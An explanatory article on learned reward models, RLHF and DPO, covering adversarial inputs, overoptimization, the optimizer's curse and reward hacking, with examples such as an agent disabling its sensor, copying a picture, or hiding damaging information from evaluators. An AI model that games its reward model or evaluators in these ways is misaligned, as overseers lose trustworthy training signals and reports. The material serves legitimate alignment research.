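# Optimizing Against a Learned Objective and Its Adversarial Inputs

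## Learned objectives, policy optimization and adversarial inputs

Machine-learning developers often use one model to score the output of another. The scoring model is a *learned objective*, a function that they fit to data, usually records of human judgment, and then use as a target. The model that produces the answers or actions is the *policy*. *Policy optimization* means changing the policy so that its outputs score higher, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The data cover only a small fraction of what a policy could produce, so the learned objective will be wrong on some inputs. An *adversarial input* is one that it scores highly, or misclassifies, although the people whose judgment it imitates would clearly disagree. During training, the policy may increasingly produce such inputs, so that its score keeps rising while the quality of its work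 falls.

### Why developers learn an objective

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. People can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but this is barely feasible when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Even then, they can often recognize good behavior.

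Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will sit and grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a model on a small number of human judgments and used it to supply the reward everywhere else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nearly all of the scores come from the model without a person judging the behavior, which saves time but also means that errors in the scores can go unnoticed.

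A learned objective can be a classifier, a reward model or a value model. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and it becomes an optimization target when someone searches for inputs that get a particular label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past an automated system that compares streams with the copyrighted original. A reward model scores a whole answer or a stretch of behavior. A value model predicts how much reward will follow from a state or action, such as a position in a game or a half-written answer. Training algorithms use value models to assign credit to individual steps, and planning programs use them to choose the next move.

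### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to build and use a reward model for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses InstructGPT to explain RLHF.

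Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model was the starting policy for reinforcement learning. A fixed copy served as the *reference model*, from which the policy was not supposed to stray far.

The team sampled several answers to the same prompt and asked a contractor to rank them, four to nine at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten because people score inconsistently. Christiano and colleagues, whose raters watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, found that comparing was easier for people than scoring in some domains and was as useful for training the model.

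**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number in place of a next word. Training adjusts it to predict which of two answers a person chose. In the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for pairs of summaries, and that Ouyang and colleagues averaged over all the pairs in a ranking, the quantity to minimize is

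$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the set of human comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns any number into a probability.

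The formula uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. It assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives an estimate of who will win. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 50% and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer is ahead by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is behind by 2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and it pushes hardest on the pairs where the prediction was most wrong.

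The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.) The loss also involves only the answers in $D$. For an answer unlike any of those, the score is whatever the network's parameters happen to produce, and no term in the loss trains it to match a person's judgment.

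Reward models are imperfect even on data like their training data. The contractors who labeled the InstructGPT comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out contractors with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate of agreement between contractors, so most of the error probably reflects human disagreement rather than a defect of the model, but the target is still noisy before any optimization starts. The survey *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts reward model failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralization. Adversarial inputs mostly belong under misgeneralization, where a model fits its data well enough but scores unfamiliar inputs badly.

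**Training the policy.** The third stage needs no human labels. The policy gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model returns a number, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the policy parameters $\phi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\big]$$

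where $\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy's distribution over answers to prompt $x$. In practice developers also subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. PPO needs a value model too, to predict the final score from a partial answer. Stiennon and colleagues gave it a network of its own, which started as a copy of the reward model, after finding that a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

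Developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop but report that most of their comparisons came from the starting policies, with only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

The procedure works well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But too much optimization can make the results worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one early reward model, optimizing them to different degrees, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.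 This is *overoptimization*, which means continuing to train after the *gold reward* has started to fall, even though the learned objective's score is still rising. The gold reward is a trusted measure of quality, either human judgment or a stronger model standing in for it.

### Two meanings of "adversarial input"

The bad answers that overoptimization produces might be slightly too long or too eager to please, which would be a systematic bias across many ordinary inputs, or they might be nonsense that happens to get a high score. "Adversarial input" here means the second kind. The term comes from research on image classifiers, where it usually has a narrower meaning, and confusing the two meanings leads to bad inferences in both directions.

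In the narrow sense, an adversarial input is a normal input that has been changed very slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a photograph that it had labeled correctly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines a perturbation-based adversarial example as an image $x$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$, where people give both images the same label but the classifier gets $x'$ right and $x$ wrong.

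In the broad sense, any input counts if people can label it and the classifier disagrees with them:

$$\{x : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Song and colleagues use the term "unrestricted adversarial examples" for adversarial inputs that need not be close to any original input. This broad definition also includes every adversarial example in the narrow sense, which must be close to an original.

Song and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter the label. They used a generative model to create new digits from scratch, rather than altering test images, and searched for ones that the classifier got wrong. Human raters, five per image, agreed with the intended digit for 88.8% of the new images. Song and colleagues point out that these results don't violate the guarantee,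 which covers only small changes to the test images.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of cases between the two extremes, ordered by what an attacker may do. In the most restricted case, the attacker gets a fixed input and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. In the next, the attacker may make any change that preserves the content, as with the cropped boxing match. Less restricted attackers may submit anything that looks like a real input, or anything with a required content, such as a picture of any cat. In the least restricted case, there is no constraint. Usage has not settled since. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, describes definitions in the literature as imprecise and, for simplicity, adopts one that requires an original image, which excludes digits made from scratch.

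Policy optimization involves adversarial inputs in the broad sense. A policy writes its answer from the prompt alone instead of slightly altering a correct answer, and the score doesn't require the result to resemble a good answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines an adversarial response for a reward model as one that gets a high score, is of low quality, and lies outside the range of answers the reward model was trained on. A single score has no meaning on its own, so the test uses pairs of answers. An attack succeeds if the reward model ranks answer 1 above answer 2 while the gold reward ranks it below. The paper reports that widely used reward models gave high scores to some answers with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle.

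Gilmer and colleagues, following an earlier definition, count an input as adversarial only if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. An ordinary training run has no attacker, only an update rule that makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. They still treat the two as related, and describe adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target. Their analysis of who moves first also applies to RLHF. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can gather samples of the attack and train on them. If the model comes first and the attacker adapts to it, the defender has to prepare for any attack. A single pass of RLHF is the harder case for the defender, since developers fix the reward model and then let the policy adapt to it. Developers can respond by collecting fresh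 comparisons.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing answers by an imperfect learned score leads to overestimates of their quality, even without adversarial inputs. The simplest case is *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied business decisions in which an analyst picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose errors happened to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from a textbook in which every option is truly worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation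 of 1. The highest of three estimates then averages about 0.85, and the highest of 30 about 2.

Answers to a prompt differ in quality, so a more realistic model lets both quality and error vary. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). The best of 10 answers then scores about 2.2 on average, the best of 1,000 about 4.6, and the best of a million about 6.9. Half of each average is error, because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores.

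Because of the curse, someone who took the score of 6.9 at face value would overestimate the winner's quality by about 3.4. But that quality is still about 3.4, compared with 1.1 for the best of 10, and it keeps rising as the number of answers grows. This remains true if the errors are twice as large. The best of a million would then score about 10.9 and have a quality of about 2.2, which is worse than before but still much better than an average answer. Selection by itself therefore does not imply that quality collapses.

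The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a *Correction to* their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with errors of the same size as before. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, where the procedure picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper understated the curse, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a separation of 1.

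Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. In the example with answers, this means halving every score. The halved scores are right on average, but their order is unchanged, so the same answer still ranks first. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine have large random errors, and the highest is 60, but each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of a certain 50. Another commenter objects that the remedy depends on how accurate the prior and the reliability estimates are. This is a serious limit for reward models, because developers often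 have the least information about the answers whose scores are least reliable.

The result of selection depends on the shape of the reward model's errors. Selection works well in the bell-curve example because every answer's error comes from the same modest distribution, whatever the answer is like. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 is nonsense, with a quality of −5, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. In a sample of 10, the nonsense hardly ever appears, and the winner's average quality is still about 1.0. In a sample of 1,000, it appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so average quality drops to about −2.3. In a sample of a million, it is practically certain to be selected. Quality therefore improves with light selection but collapses with heavy selection, as Stiennon and colleagues saw. Their data cannot show that this is the cause, because heavy-tailed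 errors, in which extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows, can also stop quality from rising, and so can a systematic bias that grows with training.

### Where people disagree

Whether real training resembles the flawed example or the harmless one depends on three questions, and researchers answer all of them differently.

A reward model can score any text, but the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model covered only about 33,000 prompts. It is plausible that some nonsense text outside that data gets a top score. It is much harder to show that every learned objective must have such inputs, however good its data and training method.

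Training may not reach adversarial inputs. If the nonsense in the example appeared once in a trillion answers instead of once in a thousand, a sample of a million would almost never include any, and the quality of the highest-scoring answer would keep rising. Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so an answer that the starting policy would almost never write can eventually become common. Whether it does depends on whether scores rise on the way to that answer, how long training runs, how tightly the developers hold the policy to the reference model, and whether anyone collects new comparisons before the policy gets there.

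Best-of-n sampling and planners that search for the action their value model rates highest both select the highest score, even when that score is a mistake. A trained policy no longer uses the reward model once training ends, and acts on whatever dispositions it learned. Some researchers expect a capable enough agent to search for the maximum of its learned objective anyway. Others hold that an agent that cares about the work itself, and uses its own evaluations only as a guide, has no reason to look for inputs that those evaluations would wrongly rate highly.

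## How the argument developed, from 2016 to current preference training

The worry about learned objectives is older than RLHF for language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. One of them is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could do this by disabling its vision.

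"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists learned reward functions among the possible causes of reward hacking. Judging a real task requires abstract concepts, such as what counts as a clean office, and a neural network may have to learn them. Researchers had already found inputs that fool neural networks, so a learned reward could have the same weakness. Amodei and colleagues add that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one dimension. An agent that can vary thousands of features of its behavior would need only one that raises the score without improving the work. They report no experiment on this possibility.

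"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats Goodhart's law as a cause of reward hacking separate from adversarial inputs to a learned reward. In its example, a robot is rewarded for using bleach because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. This distinction roughly matches the later one between systematic biases and adversarial inputs.

### Remedies proposed in 2016

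Amodei and colleagues describe the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system adapts while the reward function stays fixed. They suggest making the reward function an agent that searches the environment for scenarios that the learning system rates highly but a person labels as bad. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data while another learns to tell it from real data. The proposal works only if the checking agent is more powerful than the learning system, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they don't explain. This condition is hard to meet because developers usually try to make the learning system as capable as they can.

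Several of their other suggestions reappear in later practice. One is to train the reward function in advance, as a supervised learning problem, so that the agent can't influence it. Ordinary RLHF does this, though Amodei and colleagues noted that a reward function that has stopped learning may have other vulnerabilities. They also suggest combining several rewards by taking their average or minimum, as developers later did with reward-model ensembles, in which they combine or compare the scores of several reward models. An ensemble fails when all of its models overrate the same behavior.

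Another suggestion is to cap the reward. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 is nonsense with a quality of −5 and a score of 10, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gives an average quality of −2.3. If developers cap every score at 3 and choose at random among the answers that reach the cap, about 17 ordinary answers tie with, on average, one nonsense answer. A nonsense answer is then chosen about 6% of the time, and average quality is about 1.4. However, the cap lowers quality when the sample contains no nonsense, because selection without a cap would then average 2.3. It also doesn't prevent a bad strategy that earns an unremarkable reward, such as the robot closing its eyes.

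Amodei and colleagues also mention adversarial training, finding inputs that fool a model and training on them. They point out that adversarial counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking, so resistance to them can solve only part of the problem. Even a reward model that judged every input correctly would not stop an agent from tampering with the sensor that records its score.

### Christiano on evaluators and worst cases

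Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, wrote a series of posts between 2016 and 2018 that shifted attention from the reward function to the evaluator. He asked how an evaluator who has good judgment and is smarter than the agent being trained should assign rewards so that the agent's best strategy is to behave well. He called this problem reward engineering.

Christiano's main example is an agent that must draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needs only one picture to copy, but the evaluator would have to check every existing picture to rule out copying, so even a much smarter evaluator may miss it. The agent has an advantage because it has information about how it produced the work. Christiano preferred to let the evaluator see how the agent chose its action, perhaps by training the agent to explain itself, though he saw that an agent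 trained to get high ratings also has an incentive to leave out damaging information.

The same difficulty applies to a reward model, a learned function that scores behavior, because it takes the evaluator's place and can miss whatever an evaluator could miss. Fresh human comparisons can correct the reward model where people would clearly disagree with it, but not where they don't notice the copying.

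By early 2018 Christiano was focusing on rare failures. A system that performed well on average could still do irreversible damage if it failed badly once, and he considered this one of the most likely reasons it might be impossible to align systems built with existing methods. He worried more about malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful, than about ordinary incompetence. But incompetence can lead to malign failure when a system predicts human preferences and then searches every strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction, because a slightly wrong prediction would direct a capable search toward something people don't want.

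Christiano saw three possible approaches: adversarial training, formal verification (a mathematical proof that no input causes bad behavior) and transparency (examining a model's internal computation). He thought each was very difficult but none was clearly hopeless. For adversarial training, he gave a simple model in which the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th would take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years, so a search that has found nothing for a month may have missed many failures. Verification is difficult because nobody can write down exactly what counts as bad behavior.

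Researchers later tried adversarial training on a small version of this problem. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a classifier that filters out a language model's story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People, some using a software tool, searched for such continuations that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on these examples. The essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites this work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

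### Reward modeling as a research program

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave the fullest early statement of the plan to align agents through learned rewards, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent on it, and they assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They acknowledge that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which they call relevant to this assumption but not a contradiction of it.

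Leike and colleagues separate reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits an error in the reward function itself. Adversarial inputs are one possible source of reward gaming, since an agent in a complex enough environment might work out how to produce inputs that trick the reward model. But Leike and colleagues note that, unlike in most research on adversarial examples, the agent can't necessarily give the reward model any input it likes. It has to find a way to bring about the right sequence of observations in its environment. A robot that needs a particular pattern of pixels on its camera has to arrange real objects to produce it.

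This constraint is much weaker for a language model, because the policy writes the text that the reward model reads and can produce any string up to the length limit. The policy still has to find the right string by trial and error during training.

Leike and colleagues say that better reward models could solve reward gaming in principle. They call whether this works in practice one of the biggest open questions and "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". The remark covers reward gaming in general, including ordinary misspecification as well as adversarial inputs. They cite cases in which agents learned successfully from learned rewards, mostly in simple simulated worlds, Atari games and robot control tasks. But they also reproduce an Atari result in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its true game score collapsed.

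They suggest one way scores could go badly wrong far from the data. Modern networks typically use activation functions made of straight-line pieces, so their outputs keep growing linearly as inputs become more extreme, and the estimated reward would tend to plus or minus infinity. A network that extrapolates differently might avoid this. Text is less exposed to this mechanism because a policy picks words from a fixed vocabulary and can't make them arbitrarily large.

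Preventing reward gaming can also block good solutions, because a loophole and a brilliant solution can look alike from the outside. Leike and colleagues use the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, so a rule against unfamiliar behavior would have excluded it, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

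### What developers adopted

Leike and colleagues recommended training the reward model alongside the agent, so that people could spot an exploit and correct it. They also suggested training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, with a person reviewing each discovery before it enters the data, much as Amodei and colleagues had imagined. They warned that even if this worked, it could require more human labels than anyone could afford.

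Christiano was able to apply some of these ideas to language-model training. He joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The methods that required fewer resources became standard: collecting some new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, applying the KL penalty, and stopping training before quality fell.

All of these leave the reward model's errors largely in place and make the policy less likely to exploit them. Whether that is enough depends partly on speed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that human correction during training helps, but sees a significant risk that the policy will exploit the reward model faster than people can respond. Fresh labels also cost more as training gets longer, and a policy needs many more updates to learn a new skill than to bring out one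 it already has.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It relies on a property of the KL penalty. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against the penalty is

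$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The best policy raises the probability of high-reward answers and lowers that of low-reward ones, starting from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

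So a policy implies a reward, which depends on how much more likely it makes an answer than the reference model does. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The loss used to fit a reward model depends only on the difference between two scores, so this term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

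DPO training works like ordinary supervised learning on the human comparisons. The policy doesn't write new answers during training, and there is no reward model to give strange answers high scores. Some alignment researchers therefore expected DPO to end the worry about policies exploiting a reward model.

It does remove the search, but the implicit reward is still a learned objective, and the comparisons constrain it only at the answers they contain. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training halves the probability of the preferred answer while cutting that of the rejected answer to a hundredth. The loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.02, although the policy is now less likely to write the answer people preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which people may never have compared. If people always prefer the same answer in a pair, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between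 the two implicit rewards widens, without ever reaching a minimum, so developers still have to decide when to stop training.

DPO also has no reward model to score new answers quickly. A developer who wants the policy to learn from its own attempts needs someone or something to judge them. If a reward model judges them, the policy again learns from scores that can be wrong for unfamiliar answers, and it can move toward those errors in each new round.

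### Checkable rewards and learned graders

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no learned reward, on tasks where a program can check the answer. A rule compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. Another rule rewarded the required format. The training algorithm also needed no value model, because it judged each answer against 15 others to the same question. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

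Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. They deliberately kept the KL penalty loose by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent drift but not total drift. A loose penalty is much easier to justify when a program can verify the reward than when the reward comes from a model that gets less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

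Rules have gaps too, but people can usually find them by reading the rule. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not measure readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek-R1 also had to write and converse, and no rule was available to score those tasks, so the team brought reward models back. To train the one for helpfulness, they had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order randomized. They kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favor length. This produced 66,000 pairs. Because the judgments came from a language model, the reward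 model could inherit that model's errors and add its own.

The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because using them for longer might lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the model, explains the order differently, arguing that learned rewards are feasible only after earlier training has made the model's reasoning solid. The two explanations are compatible, since the first is about how long to use a learned reward and the second is about when to start.

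Guo and colleagues' evidence for reward hacking is a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They attribute this kind of failure to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. The run shows that a learned reward can diverge from measured ability at this scale. It is weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, because programming scores don't show whether the policy was writing nonsense or had learned a pleasing style at the expense of careful reasoning.

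Brief use of the reward models seems to have helped. Between the last intermediate version and the finished DeepSeek-R1, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. But a version of GPT-4, another learned grader, judged the answers, so part of the gain may have come from a style that language models rate higher than people do.

A written rubric falls between a rule and an overall score. Developers list specific criteria for a prompt, and a language model checks the answer against each one. Narrow questions leave less room for error than a single judgment of quality, and people can inspect the list. However, the grader is still a learned model, so a policy could find wording that leads it to mark a criterion as met when it isn't. The rubric also doesn't reward the policy for anything the list leaves out.

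For tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build, Guo and colleagues relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. They describe extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks as an open challenge, and hope that someone will develop a robust reward model.

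## The view that strong optimization will find the flaws in any learned objective

Some alignment researchers think that the defenses developers adopted, such as the KL penalty and early stopping, only postpone the problem. They expect every objective learned from data to have flaws, and a strong enough optimizer to find them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers fit the learned objective to a limited number of examples.
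2. The space of possible inputs is vastly larger than that set of examples.
3. However careful the training, the objective will therefore give some inputs the wrong score.
4. Optimization selects inputs for their high scores, so it favors inputs whose scores are too high by mistake.
5. A more capable optimizer searches more of the space, so it finds mistakes that a weaker one would miss.

They conclude that strengthening the optimizer will eventually make the results worse, unless the objective is right everywhere the optimizer can look.

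### The size of the space

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Llama 3.1 models, which some developers turn into reward models, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The number of possible answers exactly 2,048 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 words, is

$$128{,}256^{2{,}048} \approx 10^{10{,}461}$$

A million human comparisons would contain at most two million different answers. Even if each answer determined the correct score of $10^{1{,}000}$ similar ones, the comparisons would cover only about one string in $10^{9{,}455}$.

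Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no ordinary policy would write, but a policy with just two reasonable choices for each token could still write $2^{2{,}048}$ different answers, or about $10^{616}$.

### Yudkowsky, Wentworth and the planning module

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar calculation about computer security in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In his example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2{,}400}$ different inputs, and $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. Feeding it a billion random inputs per second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one.

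The security professional attributes the danger to optimization, correcting the philanthropist's conclusion that it comes from having a clever enemy: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, such as reinforcement learning, can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

Yudkowsky argues that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, rather than patch the flaws one by one. The security professional in his dialogue compares patching to hiding seven keys in seven places, which is hardly safer than hiding two because an attacker who can read one hidden file can probably read the rest.

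John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, bases his version on Goodhart's law. He argues that a proxy that looks approximately fine will break down under heavy optimization, and that aligning powerful AI will involve a lot of optimization. His examples include failures of Soviet central planning, where gaming a target was often the easiest way to meet it, so factory managers had reason to do it even if they didn't hate the planners. Wentworth's claim covers more than adversarial inputs, though. A factory that meets its quota with shoddy goods exploits a predictable gap in the target, which is closer to a systematic bias than to an adversarial input. The Soviet examples therefore support the general worry about proxies, but they are weak evidence that the optimizer will find strange, unforeseeable inputs.

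In a LessWrong discussion in early 2023, one contributor argued that an agent's own planning module would put pressure on its safety properties even if nobody was attacking it. In his example, an action model proposes actions, a world model predicts their consequences, and a value model scores the predicted outcomes. A search procedure then compares many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest score. If the value model greatly overrates some bad outcome, and the search finds a way to bring it about, the agent will choose it over every good outcome, even if nobody programmed the agent to look for errors.

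A planner can also leave people less time to react. A policy in training usually has to produce a bad answer repeatedly before it gives that answer regularly, and people may notice the problem before then. A planner can find an overrated outcome using only its own predictions, so the first sign of the error might be the action itself.

The same contributor exempted language models because they had no planning module. This makes sense for a finished model that only predicts text, but not for RLHF training, where the update rule selects for high reward-model scores whether or not the policy plans. Other participants questioned the planning argument itself, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent with good values has no reason to run such a search.

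### FAR AI's risk table

In March 2023, researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which applies the argument to a range of alignment methods. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system rely on other machine learning systems, such as reward models, to train or check it. The researchers called these systems "helpers" and asked whether the main system could exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to.

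| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning creates a strong incentive to exploit flaws in the helper because its training objective is to raise the helper's score, and an exploit raises that score as well as good work does. The same is true of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by having two models debate. Imitation learning trains a model to match human demonstrations, so there is no score to inflate. Its nearest equivalent to reward hacking is fitting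 the demonstrations too closely, which is fairly harmless. However, imitation alone reaches only about human performance.

Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. A developer trains a model to imitate people, lets it consult copies of itself on harder questions, and then trains a new model to imitate the combined result. The main system is well placed to find the copies' weaknesses, because they are the same model. But it relies on their answers, so it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail.

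Auditing tools only check the main system and don't train it, but they can still put some optimization pressure on it. If developers adjust the training of a model that fails an audit and then audit it again, they are selecting for models that pass, including models that pass for bad reasons.

The ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments. Reinforcement learning's high rating for incentive follows almost directly from how the method works, but its medium rating for ability is an empirical guess. In support, they report that, as far as they know, no machine learning system that solves a non-trivial problem has withstood a well-resourced attack. Their most striking example is the Go program KataGo. They and their collaborators trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than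 any human.

KataGo is a demanding test because its developers trained it to beat opponents. It shows that a flawed system can be much stronger than the attacker that finds its flaw. It is less direct evidence about RLHF, where the policy has to stay useful to people and a KL penalty usually limits how far it can move from the initial model.

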